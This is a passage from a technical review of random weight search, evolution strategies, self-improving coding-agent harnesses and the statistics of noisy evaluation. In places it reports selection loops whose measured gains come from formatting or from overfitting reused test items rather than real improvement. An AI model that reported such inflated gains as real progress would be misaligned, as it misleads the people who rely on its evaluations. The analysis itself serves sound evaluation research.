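These results undermine the idea that random search works by finding experts hidden among nearby weights. They do not show that random search fails, because a random change to the output scores is still a random variant that is kept only if it measures well. Dufour and colleagues explain the similarity by noting that a small change to the weights acts mostly as a shift in the output scores. A straight-line approximation of that shift correctly predicted about 90% of the changes in the model's preferred token at σ = 0.001, but 47% at σ = 0.004 and 25% at σ = 0.006. The explanation therefore fits the small noise in RandOpt better than the σ of 0.005 that Gan and Isola used to measure solution density. Dufour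 and colleagues do not rule out useful structure in the weights, and their language experiments used models of at most 7 billion parameters.

In one of their checks, the original OLMo model scored 67.7% on 200 unseen Countdown problems, unselected random variants averaged 69.4%, and variants from the top 50 averaged 69.7%. Random noise improved this model by 1.7 points on average, and choosing the best variants out of thousands added only 0.3 more. The single best variant gained 11 points on the examples used to select it but 2.4 on unseen ones, so most of its apparent advantage was luck.

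The score can also rise without the model becoming better at the task. Gan and Isola marked a 3B model's GSM8K answers strictly, counting a correct number in the wrong format as an error. RandOpt reached 86.7%. Of this, 19.0 points came from problems that the original model had solved but formatted wrongly, and 12.3 from problems it had got wrong. RandOpt lost 0.7 points on problems the original model had solved. Marking appears to be more lenient in the main results, where the same model starts at 79.8% and gains only 7.3 points. Much of GRPO's gain also came from formatting.

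The chemistry test is a worse example. Dufour and colleagues found that all three Qwen models they tested ended at exactly 31.9% with either kind of noise, the same score a model would get by always naming the most common type of reaction.

### Why the variants are specialists

Gan and Isola scored 500 variants on seven tasks and compared the rankings. Their measure, spectral discordance, is one minus the average correlation between the rankings for different tasks. It is 0 if the rankings are identical and about 1 if performance on one task doesn't predict performance on the others. Spectral discordance rose steadily with model size, and the changes that helped one task most tended to hurt others.

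This is plausible because pretraining, the first and longest stage of a language model's training, reduces the average error over many kinds of text. At the minimum of an average, the slopes for the separate tasks must add up to zero, but each need not be zero. To a first approximation, a small change that reduces the error on one task therefore increases it on others. Yet for any single task with a nonzero slope, half of all small changes are improvements. Gan and Isola likewise point out that the error landscape can be flat for the average and steep for each task. This argument is only a sketch for real models, because the tests are not part of the pretraining error and most of the models had received further training.

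To see what creates these conditions, they trained small networks to continue a curve by predicting its next value. They then drew 1,000 random variants of each network and looked for ones that could continue a particular straight line.

- **An untrained network** produced nothing useful, since small changes to its weights hardly altered its output.
- **A network trained on a mixture** of lines, sine waves, square waves and other shapes produced variants that continued the curve in many different ways, and some of them followed the line closely.
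- **A network trained only on straight lines** was already almost perfect, so random changes could not improve it.

The effect seems to depend on variety in training, which leaves the network close to several behaviours, so that small changes can switch it from one to another. Gan and Isola acknowledge that it is an open question whether this also explains the effect in language models.

Liu, in *When does RandOpt work?*, built an even simpler version with only sine waves and compared RandOpt with Adam, a standard gradient method. When the network had to generate short curves, Adam's error was about 30 times smaller. When the curves were at least five times as long as those in training, RandOpt did better, with an error of 0.081 against 0.234 in the clearest case. Liu suggests that long curves make the error landscape too rugged for slopes to be informative. Adam also tended to produce outputs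 close to zero. The results varied with the random seed and Liu did not tune either method systematically, so they are only tentative evidence of where guessing might work better.

The effect does not extend to every large network. Gan and Isola perturbed the language part of a model that answers questions about images, and its accuracy rose from 56.6% to 69.0%. But when Dufour and colleagues perturbed an image-recognition model with 6.7 billion parameters and refitted its final layer, accuracy rose by at most one percentage point.

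### Combining the noise into one step

RandOpt discards all but the best variants. An evolution strategy uses every score, including the bad ones. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, repeat the following step:

1. Draw N noise vectors ε₁ to ε_N and score the model with each one added.
2. Convert the scores to standard units, Z₁ to Z_N, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
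3. Move the weights by α × (1/N) × (Z₁ε₁ + … + Z_Nε_N), where α sets the step length.

The update moves the weights towards the noise of variants that scored above average and away from the noise of those that scored below. Suppose the score changes linearly with the weights, and let u be the direction of steepest ascent. Then Z is the component of ε along u, and Zε averages to u over many draws. The strategy therefore estimates the direction of the gradient (the list of slopes for all the weights) without calculating any slopes.

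The same simplified case shows what is lost by keeping only the winner. With n weights, the best of 30 random directions has about 2.0/√n of its length pointing uphill. Combining all 30 gives √(30/n), or 5.5/√n. With 5,000 directions, the best one gives 3.7/√n and combining them all gives 71/√n. These figures assume exact scores, and noisy scores reduce the advantage of combining.

Even the combined step is a very poor estimate in a large model. With 30 noise vectors and 3 billion parameters, only about one part in 10,000 of its length points uphill. Researchers had generally assumed that this would make the method hopeless. Qiu and colleagues report that earlier work used populations of 10,000 or more on networks with at most a few million parameters. Their own experiments used a population of 30 on models with up to 8 billion parameters, and changed every parameter.

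On Countdown, their strategy raised the 3B Qwen model from 10.0% to 60.5%, while PPO reached 20.1% and GRPO 32.5%. The smallest Qwen model went from 0.1% to 14.4%, and neither gradient method got it above 0.5%. Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for every evolution run but tuned the gradient methods separately for each model. Gan and Isola later found that the evolution strategy again scored highest on the 3B model, with 55.6% against 35.3% for PPO and 32.6% for GRPO. Gan worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent check.

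Random changes to a trained model most likely succeed because only a few independent directions affect the score, so the large number of parameters slows the search much less than it otherwise would. Cendra and colleagues cite an experiment in which a Qwen2.5 model reached 91% on GSM8K with only 13 parameters trained.

Later work has tried to reduce the computation the search needs. Cendra and colleagues describe one method, EGGROLL, which uses simplified noise that takes little compute to generate and can run with hundreds of thousands of variants. Their own method searched only 64 random directions and used earlier scores to choose each new variant. With 200 evaluations, it matched or beat the best single variant from 1,000 RandOpt guesses in most of their tests.

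### Reusing the scored variants

Zhang and colleagues combined RandOpt's variants into one model, which removes the need for a vote. To check first whether the good variants had anything in common, they split the best ones into two random halves and compared the halves as groups. Comparing variants in pairs reveals little because random directions in so large a space are nearly at right angles anyway, and Dufour and colleagues, as expected, found no clustering among their top 50. In all 25 combinations of model and task, Zhang and colleagues found that the two halves varied along sets of directions that overlapped more than chance would predict. But the halves' averages reliably pointed the same way in only 10 of the combinations, so averaging good variants is not a dependable method.

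CoRP starts with 500 variants. It averages the best ones, giving higher-scoring variants more weight, to get a provisional direction. It then recalculates the average, giving more weight to variants that point along this direction and less to those with a large component at right angles to it. CoRP accepts the result as a single change to the model's weights only if it also helps on examples that weren't used to build it. After an accepted change, the search can start again from the new weights, which makes selection cumulative.

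CoRP averaged 50.0%, compared with 41.9% for the original models and 56.3% for RandOpt's vote. It used 14.6% of RandOpt's search budget and needs only one answer per question. PPO and GRPO averaged 47.7% and 48.8% with the full budget. CoRP's reported lead of 6.5 points over the best single variant will be smaller if Zhang and colleagues' figure for that variant is too low. Variants that solve different problems are hard to merge because one set of weights has to replace them all, which probably explains much of the remaining gap to the vote. CoRP also needs a reliable numerical score, and the experiments did not test it on looser goals such as human preferences.

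### What the starting point cost

All these searches begin with weights that gradient descent produced. When Gan and Isola applied RandOpt to untrained networks, its score stayed near zero at every size, so size alone is not enough. RandOpt also failed to improve GPT-2, which is trained but has only 0.1 billion parameters. On Countdown, the large gains began at about 1.5 billion parameters. In the abstract of the conference version, Gan and Isola attribute the scarcity of good variants to "smaller or insufficiently trained models".

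A full RandOpt search generates a million answers of up to 1,024 tokens each. By the paper's count, generation takes 2 FLOP per parameter and token, while training takes 6 because it also needs a backward pass. The whole search thus uses no more computation than training the same model on about 340 million tokens. If the model was trained on a trillion tokens, gradient descent had already used about 3,000 times as much computation before the search began.

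Guessing also cannot improve the model indefinitely. RandOpt's accuracy flattened as N grew, even on a logarithmic scale, and its advantage over the original model shrank in the largest models. Gan and Isola suggest that further progress may require searching farther from the trained weights, where good solutions could again be so rare that only a more structured search would find them.

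## Measuring variants: the price of a test and its noise

A computer can make a variant in moments, at almost no cost, by adding random noise to a model's weights. Finding out whether the noise helped requires a test, and tests of useful systems are slow and expensive. Even when a language model writes each variant, testing it usually costs far more than writing it.

*Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada, 2026) lists the costs of SIFT, a system for improving a coding agent. A coding agent consists of a language model and a harness, the code that gives the model tools, prompts and a working procedure. SIFT changes only the harness. It tests variants on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages.

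| Step | Model | Price | Processor time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write one change | gpt-5-mini | $0.12 | 0.19 CPU-hours |
| Compare two variants with a language-model judge | gpt-5.4 | $0.044 | 0.004 CPU-hours |
| Test one variant on 50 tasks | o3-mini | $6.00 | 2.6 CPU-hours |

Testing a variant costs 50 times as much as writing it. If the search tests every variant and uses no judge, tests make up 98% of the total cost, and halving the cost of writing variants would save only 1%.

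The price of a test also depends on the variant. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that the choice of harness changed token use, and so cost, by a factor of 40, while the pass rate on the same tasks changed by at most 8 points. A count of evaluations can therefore hide large differences in cost. Even the 8-point difference in pass rate was not much bigger than the noise in a 50-task test.

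### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose an agent can solve 30% of all tasks of a certain kind, and each test uses 50 of them drawn at random. The score will vary from test to test. The typical size of this variation, called the standard error, is √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the true success rate and n is the number of tasks. Here it is 6.5 percentage points, so about one test in three will give a score below 23.5% or above 36.5%. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting this standard error with every pass/fail score.

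A search has to compare two scores, and both are noisy. If the parent and the variant each get their own random tasks, the variances add up and the standard error of the difference is √(2p(1 − p)/n), or 9.2 points for 50 tasks. The variant would have to score 18 points higher than its parent to lead by two standard errors, the usual threshold for ruling out luck. For a gain of d to reach that threshold, each variant needs

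n = 4 × 2p(1 − p)/d²

tasks. To separate 30% from 31%, this gives 4 × 0.42/0.01², or about 16,800 tasks. At $0.12 a task, the bill is about $2,000 per variant. Halving the gain to half a point quadruples the bill to about $8,000.

These figures are still too low to detect a gain reliably. If the true gain is exactly 1 point, the search will miss it about half the time, because the measured gain will be below 1 point. Miller gives a formula for the sample size needed to detect a gain with a chosen probability. For a probability of 80%, the formula replaces the 4 with 7.85, which means about 33,000 tasks and $4,000 per variant.

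Improvements take more tasks to detect as the system gets better, because the remaining gains tend to get smaller. For example, on the smooth bowl, the gains shrink in proportion to the remaining distance. Scores close to 100% are less noisy, which offsets part of the increase. Distinguishing 90% from 91% takes about 6,900 tasks per variant. An improvement from 99% to 99.1% also removes a tenth of the remaining errors, but takes about 75,000 tasks per variant to detect.

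Fu and colleagues saw this noise when they retested agents on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. One agent had scored 51.7% during the search, the highest score in that run. In three retests on the same 60 tasks, the unchanged agent scored 38.3%, 45.0% and 43.3%.

### Testing every variant on the same tasks

Giving all variants the same tasks makes comparisons more precise without adding tests, because no variant gets an easier set. Any two variants tend to fail the hard tasks and pass the easy ones, so much of the variation from task difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other.

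Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, measured the effect of testing two models on the same tasks, using more than 100,000 pairs of models. The standard error of the difference between two scores was usually about the same as that of a single score, so sharing tasks roughly halves the variance of the difference compared with using separate tasks. Distinguishing a score of 30% from one of 31% then takes about 8,400 tasks and $1,000 per variant.

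The saving can be larger if the variants are very similar. With pass/fail scores, the variance comes almost entirely from the tasks that one variant passes and the other fails. Wang's rule implies that two agents that each pass about 30% of tasks disagree on about 21% of them. If a variant disagreed with its parent on only 5%, about 2,000 tasks would be enough. But even two identical copies of an agent disagree on some tasks, because a language model's output is partly random. On a task that an agent solves half the time, two copies will disagree half the time.

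Wang calls this randomness "prediction noise" and the variation due to the choice of tasks "data noise". Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces prediction noise. In an example by Miller, where the tasks' chances of success are spread evenly from zero to one, prediction noise makes up two thirds of the variance of a score. Running every task twice cuts the variance by a third and running it four times cuts it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds.

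For estimating one score, running new tasks is a better use of money than repeating old ones, because doubling the number of tasks doubles the cost but halves the variance. Repeats become useful when there are no new tasks left, which happens quickly. Polyglot has 225 tasks, so 16,800 task runs would require about 75 passes through the whole benchmark.

Repeats help more when comparisons use shared tasks, because sharing has already removed much of the data noise. Wang reports that on HumanEval, which has 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models had to differ by 11 points to be clearly distinguishable on separate tasks and by 8 points on shared tasks. Averaging repeated runs on shared tasks reduced this to between 2 and 4 points.

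Repeating the test does not remove the data noise. Wang gives the example of two models that each answer 100 true-or-false questions the same way every time, one getting 50 right and the other 52. Rerunning the test would produce the same scores, but a different set of 100 questions could easily reverse the order. Repeats can therefore show which model is better on these questions, but not which is better at the skill the questions are meant to test.

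Data noise, which repeating a test doesn't remove, matters even when variants are closely related. In two training runs that started from the same model, Wang found that the data noise on SWE-bench Verified was about one sixth of the prediction noise. If variants of a 30% coding agent behaved the same way, unlimited repeats of a 50-task test would still leave a standard error of about 1.1 points on the difference, so a 1-point gain would remain undetectable.

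Lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how randomly it chooses its words, does not reliably reduce the total noise, and Miller advises against doing it just for that purpose. In one of his examples, setting the temperature to zero makes the model give the more likely answer every time, which removes the prediction noise but triples the data noise, the variance due to the choice of questions. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that the total noise was similar at low and high temperature, but more of it was data noise at low temperature.

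Adding near-copies of existing tasks doesn't help much either. The maths test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are 250 problems, each in ten languages. Treating them as 2,500 independent questions gave Miller a standard error of 0.86 points, while the correct calculation gave 1.62.

### Screening and choosing tasks

A search can save money by abandoning bad variants early. The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, tests each variant on 10 tasks and gives the 50-task test only to those that pass. At SIFT's prices, the 10-task test costs $1.20 and the 50-task test costs $6.00. If half of all variants are broken and the first test catches them, only the other half need the second test, so the average cost per variant falls from $6.00 to $4.20.

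A good variant may fail the screen. An agent that solves 30% of tasks has a 2.8% chance of failing ten in a row and a 24% chance of failing four in a row. SIFT uses only four tasks, but they are easy and meant to catch broken code. Screening also doesn't reduce the testing needed to separate good variants from slightly better ones, since both pass.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine, a related system, adjusts the number of tasks for each variant as results come in and draws the tasks at random from the whole benchmark. Fu and colleagues object that a variant can then look good just because it received easy tasks. To avoid this, SIFT tests every variant on the same 50 tasks.

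Another way to test with fewer tasks is to choose ones that the change is likely to affect. Suppose a change raises the success rate from 30% to 40% on a tenth of all tasks and has no effect on the rest. Detecting the overall gain of 1 point takes about 16,800 tasks per variant, while detecting the 10-point gain on the affected tasks takes fewer than 200.

*Verify Smarter, Evolve Further* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called HarnessLens. A language model reads records of earlier runs, proposes a change to correct a particular behaviour, and picks tasks where that behaviour matters, plus some where the change might do harm. The parent and the variant both run on this batch of at least five tasks. If the variant does better without visible harm, both run on another batch in which at most two tasks are repeats. The variant replaces its parent only if its score improves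 on the new batch and the records show that its behaviour has changed as intended.

HarnessLens was limited to 200 task runs and language-model sessions combined, while three competing methods could use 300, 660 and 4,800 task runs. Xu and colleagues report average gains of 7.6% to 13.6% on tasks not used in the search, depending on the harness. Five tasks are far too few to detect a small gain statistically, so the decision depends heavily on how well a language model reads the records. Harm on tasks outside the two batches can go unnoticed.

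The method also needs a change with a known purpose. A random change to a model's weights has no purpose, so no one can tell in advance which tasks it will affect.

### Small stand-in models

The cheapest way to run more tests is to use a less expensive model. Fu and colleagues note that earlier researchers typically switched to a cheaper coding model because tests accounted for most of the cost of the search. But a change that helps the cheaper model may not help the model people want to improve.

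Gains from harnesses seem to carry over at least in part. The harnesses that SIFT found with o3-mini and Qwen3-30B also raised the Polyglot scores of gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.4-mini.

This approach is less promising for random changes to weights. Noise drawn for a small model has the wrong number of entries for a larger one, so a successful variant can't be transferred directly. The hit rate doesn't carry over either. Gan and Isola found that it rose steeply with model size, so the search would have looked hopeless in tests on their smallest model.

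### SIFT and judges that read the code

A judge is a language model that compares variants by reading their code without running it. SIFT uses one to decide which variants to develop further and which to test first:

1. Pick a parent from the archive, a store of earlier variants, and have a language model write a change to it. Run the result on the four easy tasks and discard it if it fails.
2. Have the judge compare the new variant with up to ten of the strongest variants in the archive, one at a time. The judge reads the source files but sees no benchmark tasks or results.
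3. Combine all the wins and losses so far into one ranking.
4. Put the variant in the queue for the 50-task test. Variants with a high judge ranking and a high accuracy ranking go first.

The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every variant i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = θᵢ/(θᵢ + θⱼ)

A variant with twice the strength of another should win two comparisons in three. SIFT estimates the strengths that best fit all the recorded results, so a win against a strong variant counts for more than a win against a weak one. It also adds the same small number of imaginary wins to both sides of every pair. Without these, a new variant that had won all its comparisons could have infinite strength.

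To choose parents, SIFT ranks the archive by judge strength and by test accuracy, counting from zero for the best. Its chance of picking a variant is proportional to e^−(judge rank + accuracy rank) divided by one plus the number of times the variant has already been a parent. If neither has been a parent before, SIFT is 7.4 times as likely to pick a variant that comes first in both rankings as one that comes second in both. Writing and testing run in parallel, and a variant can become a parent before its test is finished. Until then, SIFT uses the accuracy of the variant's own parent.

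Ten comparisons cost $0.44, about one fourteenth of the price of a full test. With Qwen3-30B as the coding model, SIFT raised the score on all 225 Polyglot tasks from 20.0% to 31.1% in 30 steps. The search cost $34.30, including $4.10 for the judge, and used 224 CPU-hours. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 30.5% with 347 CPU-hours. The standard error of a score near 31% on 225 tasks is about 3 points, so the two scores are too close to show a difference in accuracy, but SIFT used about a third less CPU time.

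With o3-mini as the coding model and gpt-5.4 as the judge, a search costing $150 and using 42 CPU-hours raised the score from 14.2% to 35.1%. Elsewhere, Fu and colleagues list what appears to be the same result as a 20-step run costing $86.80, so the exact price is uncertain. Three more searches ended between 32.0% and 35.6%. The only search without the judge reached 29.8%, and a single search is weak evidence of how much the judge contributed. gpt-5.4 is also a stronger model than o3-mini, so the agent was not improving itself unaided.

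The judge's ranking was useful but imperfect. When the judge read complete files for 50 variants from the Qwen search, the rank correlation between its ranking and measured accuracy was 0.68, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. When it read only the lists of changes, the correlation fell to 0.40.

On Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of long command-line tasks, choosing the final agent by the judge's preference worked better than choosing it by test score. The agent with the highest score during the search had solved 19 of 50 tasks. Over three full runs of the 89-task benchmark, it averaged 28.1%, slightly below the starting agent's 29.2%. The judge's favourite had solved 18 of 50 but averaged 36.7%. Picking the top scorer favours lucky results, an effect known as the winner's curse. The judge had also found faults in the top scorer's code. One new feature was off by default, and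 a rewritten tool that supposedly kept the same command session started a new one on every call.

Fu and colleagues found that their judge favoured cautious changes, and that a weaker judge, gpt-5, ordered the five variants it ranked highest no better than chance. A single strength score also hides trade-offs, such as a change that helps with long debugging tasks but hurts on simple ones. Judging also works only if a language model can read the variants. It can read source code, but it can't assess a list of a billion random changes to a network's weights.

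### Self-improvement without task tests

*Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (Ren, Rong and colleagues, 2026) removes benchmark tests from the search. Its method, ELITE, runs for ten rounds. In each round, a language model looks for weaknesses in the agent's code, proposes seven improvements, and implements each in a separate copy of the same parent. Fixed checks remove copies that fail to compile, cannot load their tools or alter files they should not touch.

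The model then reads the remaining copies and looks for changes that work well together, overlap or conflict. It combines a compatible selection of them into one new version, which replaces the parent if it passes stricter checks, including short trial runs of its tool calls and main procedure. These checks show whether the agent runs, but not how well it solves tasks.

In one case, a copy reported whether a command had failed but timed out on long output, while another could read long output but didn't report failures. The combined version returned all 100,000 lines of a trial output with the correct error code.

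Ren and colleagues compared ELITE with the two Gödel machines, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the language model for all three. Each method ran three times. The scores are averages in per cent on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a set of harder software problems, and 50 tasks each from SWE-bench Verified and Polyglot:

| Method | Task runs during search | Cost | Hours | Pro | Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
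| Starting agent | | | | 60.0 | 64.0 | 64.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 810 | $45 | 43.2 | 86.7 | 63.3 | 62.7 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 800 | $30 | 15.7 | 88.3 | 65.3 | 64.7 |
| ELITE | 0 | $8 | 4.9 | 85.6 | 73.3 | 69.3 |

The Pro scores favour the two Gödel machines because both machines used the same 60 tasks to guide their searches. Their gains hardly carried over to the other benchmarks, where ELITE did better. The time comparison depends on how many processes each method ran in parallel. The three repeats reduce the noise from separate searches and random answers, but all the scores still depend on the same 50 or 60 tasks.

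With Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE raised the Pro score from 33.3% to 45.6%, less than the other two methods, which reached 50.0% and 48.3%. ELITE again did best on Verified and Polyglot, although each of the other methods had only one run.

Without tests, the search cannot detect when it makes the agent worse. Ren and colleagues tested the successive versions from one DeepSeek run after it had finished and found that two of the five accepted updates had lowered the score. Of the seven copies in the first successful round, six scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and one scored 3.3%. The combined version scored 81.7%, slightly below the best copy, a difference the search had no way to detect.

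Testing did produce a higher score on the target benchmark. The researchers ran all seven copies on 30 Pro tasks in every round, a total of 210 task runs per round, and kept the best copy instead of combining them. The final agent reached 91.7%, compared with 85.6% for ELITE. It scored lower than ELITE on Verified (70.0%) and Polyglot (62.0%), which suggests that part of its advantage was specific to the benchmark used for selection. The result comes from a single search.

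The fixed checks were essential to ELITE. Without them, its average across the three benchmarks fell to 52.0%, below the starting agent's 62.7%. The checks test whether a variant works at all, which takes far fewer resources than measuring how good it is.

ELITE also began with an agent that had obvious faults. In the run Ren and colleagues examined, the first accepted update raised the Pro score by 21.7 points, and the other four together added only 5. They expect that once the obvious faults are gone, further progress will depend more on how the agent behaves on actual tasks, which is harder to judge from the code.

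## Selecting variants: how much a round can gain and how it misleads

After testing the variants, the loop keeps the one with the highest score. If the scores are exact, the gain depends mainly on how much the variants differ in quality and only weakly on their number. If the scores are noisy, the winner is partly lucky and its score overstates its quality. A flaw in the test can also raise a variant's score without improving the variant.

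### How good the best of N is

Suppose the variants' true quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The chance that a variant lies more than z standard deviations above the average falls roughly like e^(−z²/2). The best of N variants usually lies near the level that one variant in N exceeds. Setting e^(−z²/2) equal to 1/N puts that level roughly σ√(2 ln N) above the average.

A short proof in *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) shows that the average cannot be higher than this. Measure quality from the average variant, let M be the best of the N values, and let t be any positive number. Then e^(tM) is at most the sum of e^(tX) over all N variants X, and each term in that sum averages e^(σ²t²/2). The average of e^(tM) is therefore at most N × e^(σ²t²/2). Because the exponential curve bends upwards, e raised to the average of tM cannot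 exceed the average of e^(tM). Taking logarithms and dividing by t gives

average of M ≤ (ln N)/t + σ²t/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2 ln N)/σ, where it equals σ√(2 ln N). The proof also works if the variants' qualities are correlated.

The true average is somewhat lower, because the tail of the bell curve is thinner than e^(−z²/2). For independent variants, *On the cover time of the emerging giant* (2018) subtracts about (ln ln N + 1.38)/√(8 ln N) standard deviations. For 1,000 variants, this lowers the estimate from 3.72 to 3.27, close to the exact value of 3.24.

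| Variants | Average lead of the best, in standard deviations | √(2 ln N) | Most bits the choice can convey |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.9 | 5.3 | 19.9 |

Going from a thousand variants to a million takes 1,000 times as many tests but multiplies the gain by only 1.5. Doubling the spread σ doubles the gain without any extra tests, as long as it doesn't make the average variant worse.

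The average variant is usually worse than its parent, so the best variant's lead over the average overstates its gain over the parent. If the average variant is 5 points worse than its parent and the standard deviation σ is 2 points, the best of 100 is about 2.5 × 2 = 5 points above average, which only matches the parent. The best of 1,000 is about 1.5 points better than the parent.

The bell curve is also an assumption. If large successes are more common than they would be under a bell curve, a big round gains more. With an exponential tail, for example, the best of 1,000 variants averages 6.5 standard deviations above the mean instead of 3.2. If quality has a ceiling, a big round gains less.

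### How much information a choice conveys

Another way to measure selection is in bits, where one bit is the information needed to halve the number of possibilities. *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* gives the example of two parents with 16 children, of whom two survive to breed. Selection has halved the possibilities three times, from 16 to two, which is three bits. Choosing one variant out of N conveys at most log₂ N bits, and less if the outcome was predictable.

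This limits how quickly a search can find a hidden string of 100 bits, which takes about 100 bits of information to identify. *OneMax in Black-Box Models with Several Restrictions* (2015) uses the same reasoning to find lower limits for searches that make λ variants per round. Counting the parent, such a search chooses among λ + 1 strings, so it gains at most log₂(λ + 1) bits per round. With one variant per round, it gains at most one bit and needs at least about 100 rounds, while the basic loop takes about 1,070. With 1,000 variants per round, it gains at most 10 bits and might finish in 10 rounds, but that would take 10,000 evaluations, and the maximum gain per evaluation would fall from one bit to a hundredth of a bit.

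The bound applies only to the choice of a winner, and the scores contain more information than that. A complete ranking of 30 variants can convey up to log₂(30!), or 108 bits, compared with 4.9 bits for the winner alone. This is one reason an evolution strategy, which uses every score, gains more from the same tests than a loop that keeps only the best variant.

### Many small rounds or one large one

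Suppose a search can afford 10,000 evaluations, and that each new parent produces variants with the same spread σ around its own quality. The gains then add up from round to round:

| Rounds | Variants per round | Total gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 3.9σ |
| 10 | 1,000 | 32σ |
| 100 | 100 | 251σ |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1,540σ |
| 10,000 | 1 | 3,990σ |

The last row assumes the loop keeps the parent when the variant is worse, as it is half the time. The average gain is then 0.4σ per evaluation, the same as on the straight slope discussed earlier.

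Useful changes become rarer as the system improves, so no real search gains thousands of standard deviations. But small rounds also have an advantage in experiments where useful changes become rarer. *Offspring Population Size Matters when Comparing Evolutionary Algorithms with Self-Adjusting Mutation Rates* (2019) tested searches on the metric that counts correct bits, with strings of 10,000 to 100,000 bits and up to 3,200 variants per round. Small rounds needed the fewest evaluations in total.

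Large rounds save time when many computers are available. In the simple model, 1,000 computers can test 1,000 variants in the time one computer takes to test one. This raises the gain per round from 0.4σ to 3.2σ, so the search goes eight times as fast but uses 1,000 times the computation per round. RandOpt, an extreme case, tests thousands of variants in a single round.

### The winner's curse

The calculations so far assume exact scores. Suppose instead that the variants' true quality has a standard deviation of 2 points and the test adds noise with a standard deviation of 6.5 points. That is the standard error of a 50-task test for an agent that solves 30% of tasks. The variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √(2² + 6.5²) = 6.8 points. The highest-scoring of 100 variants therefore scores 2.5 × 6.8, or about 17 points, above average.

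Most of that lead is luck. If quality and noise both follow bell curves, the share of a variant's lead that is real averages

h² = (variance of true quality)/(variance of the scores) = 2²/6.8² = 0.086

Multiplying the winner's apparent lead of 17 points by 0.086 gives a real lead of about 1.5 points. The best of the 100 variants is actually about 5 points above average, but it probably won't get the top score. With 1,000 variants, the winner's apparent lead rises to 22 points, but its real lead rises to only 1.9.

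A loop that tests one variant at a time has a similar problem. Suppose a variant is 6.5 points worse than its parent, and the noise in the comparison has a standard deviation of 6.5 points. The variant has a 16% chance of scoring higher than its parent. If it does, the loop accepts it, and the measured gain is too high by an average of 1.53 × 6.5, or 9.9 points, according to a formula that Hu and Tang (2026) give in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*. On average, the loop records an improvement of 3.4 points when it has replaced the parent with a variant that is 6.5 points worse.

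The winner's curse also affects public rankings of language models. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, examined 173 entries on the 500 problems of SWE-bench Verified. They repeatedly drew a random sample of the problems, ranked the entries on it and compared the winner's score on the sample with its score on the full set. After adjusting for the sample size, they estimated that the top score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The record had risen 13 times in 2025, seven times by less than 0.9 points. Thirteen entries were too close to the top to be reliably separated.

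The inflation here is 0.9 points, compared with 15 in the example above, because the benchmark has ten times as many tasks, all entries attempt the same ones, and many of the 173 entries are too weak to win by luck. A search that tests closely related variants on 50 tasks lacks two of these protections, because its test is small and few of its variants are too weak to win by luck.

### Loops that reuse the same test

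In Hu and Tang's experiments, small Qwen language models rewrote their own instructions. In each of 20 rounds, the model wrote four new versions, and the loop kept the best version if it scored higher than the current one on a set of test items. As in most such systems, these items were the same in every round. The researchers also scored the results on 600 other items not used in the search.

With 16 test items, the loop's final score on those items was 13 to 20 points higher than its accuracy on the 600 held-out items. With 256 items, the gap was 1 to 5 points. On Banking77, which tests sorting bank customers' questions by topic, a loop's score on its 16 test items rose by 12.5 points, while its accuracy on the held-out items fell by 0.6 points, which is within the noise.

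Part of the problem was that only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first were improvements, depending on the model and task. The first rewrite, which replaced a one-sentence instruction, often helped. Stronger models wrote improvements only slightly more often. When improvements are rare and the test is noisy, the loop will mostly select rewrites that are no better but scored well by chance.

More test items led to better instructions on TREC, where the model sorts questions by type. A 1.5B model gained 13.7 points with 16 items and 24.2 with 256. On GSM8K maths problems, using 256 items instead of 16 made no clear difference, and no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points.

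Stricter acceptance rules did not help overall. One rule picked the best rewrite on half of the items and accepted it only if it also won on the other half. Averaged over four combinations of model and task, loops using this rule with 16 items finished 1.6 points below loops that kept the best-scoring rewrite, although the difference was within the noise. A standard significance test was too strict for TREC and reduced the gain by 7.4 points for the smaller model and 12.3 for the larger one.

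Hu and Tang suggest this may be because the loop keeps the inflated score of any lucky instruction it accepts, and later rewrites have to beat that score on the same items. If the current instruction's score is 10 points too high, a rewrite that is really 5 points better will lose unless it is lucky too. The simple loop therefore becomes stricter as it runs. This blocks harmful rewrites as well as good ones, so an additional rule helps less. The experiments are consistent with this explanation but do not isolate it.

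They also found overstated gains outside their own loops when they tested GEPA, a program that improves instructions by having a language model study failures. With 16 validation items and about 1,000 test calls, the reported gain on TREC was 38.8 points, but the real gain was 19.2. When GEPA started from its own best program, the reported further gains were 25 points on both TREC and Banking77, but the real ones were 1.6 and 4.1 points.

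More validation items made GEPA's reported gains more accurate but did not improve its programs. For the same number of test calls, smaller validation sets let it try many more programs, which seems to have made up for choosing among them less reliably. All these experiments searched for better instructions, so the best balance between trying more variants and testing each one more thoroughly could differ for code or weights.

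### Retesting the finalists

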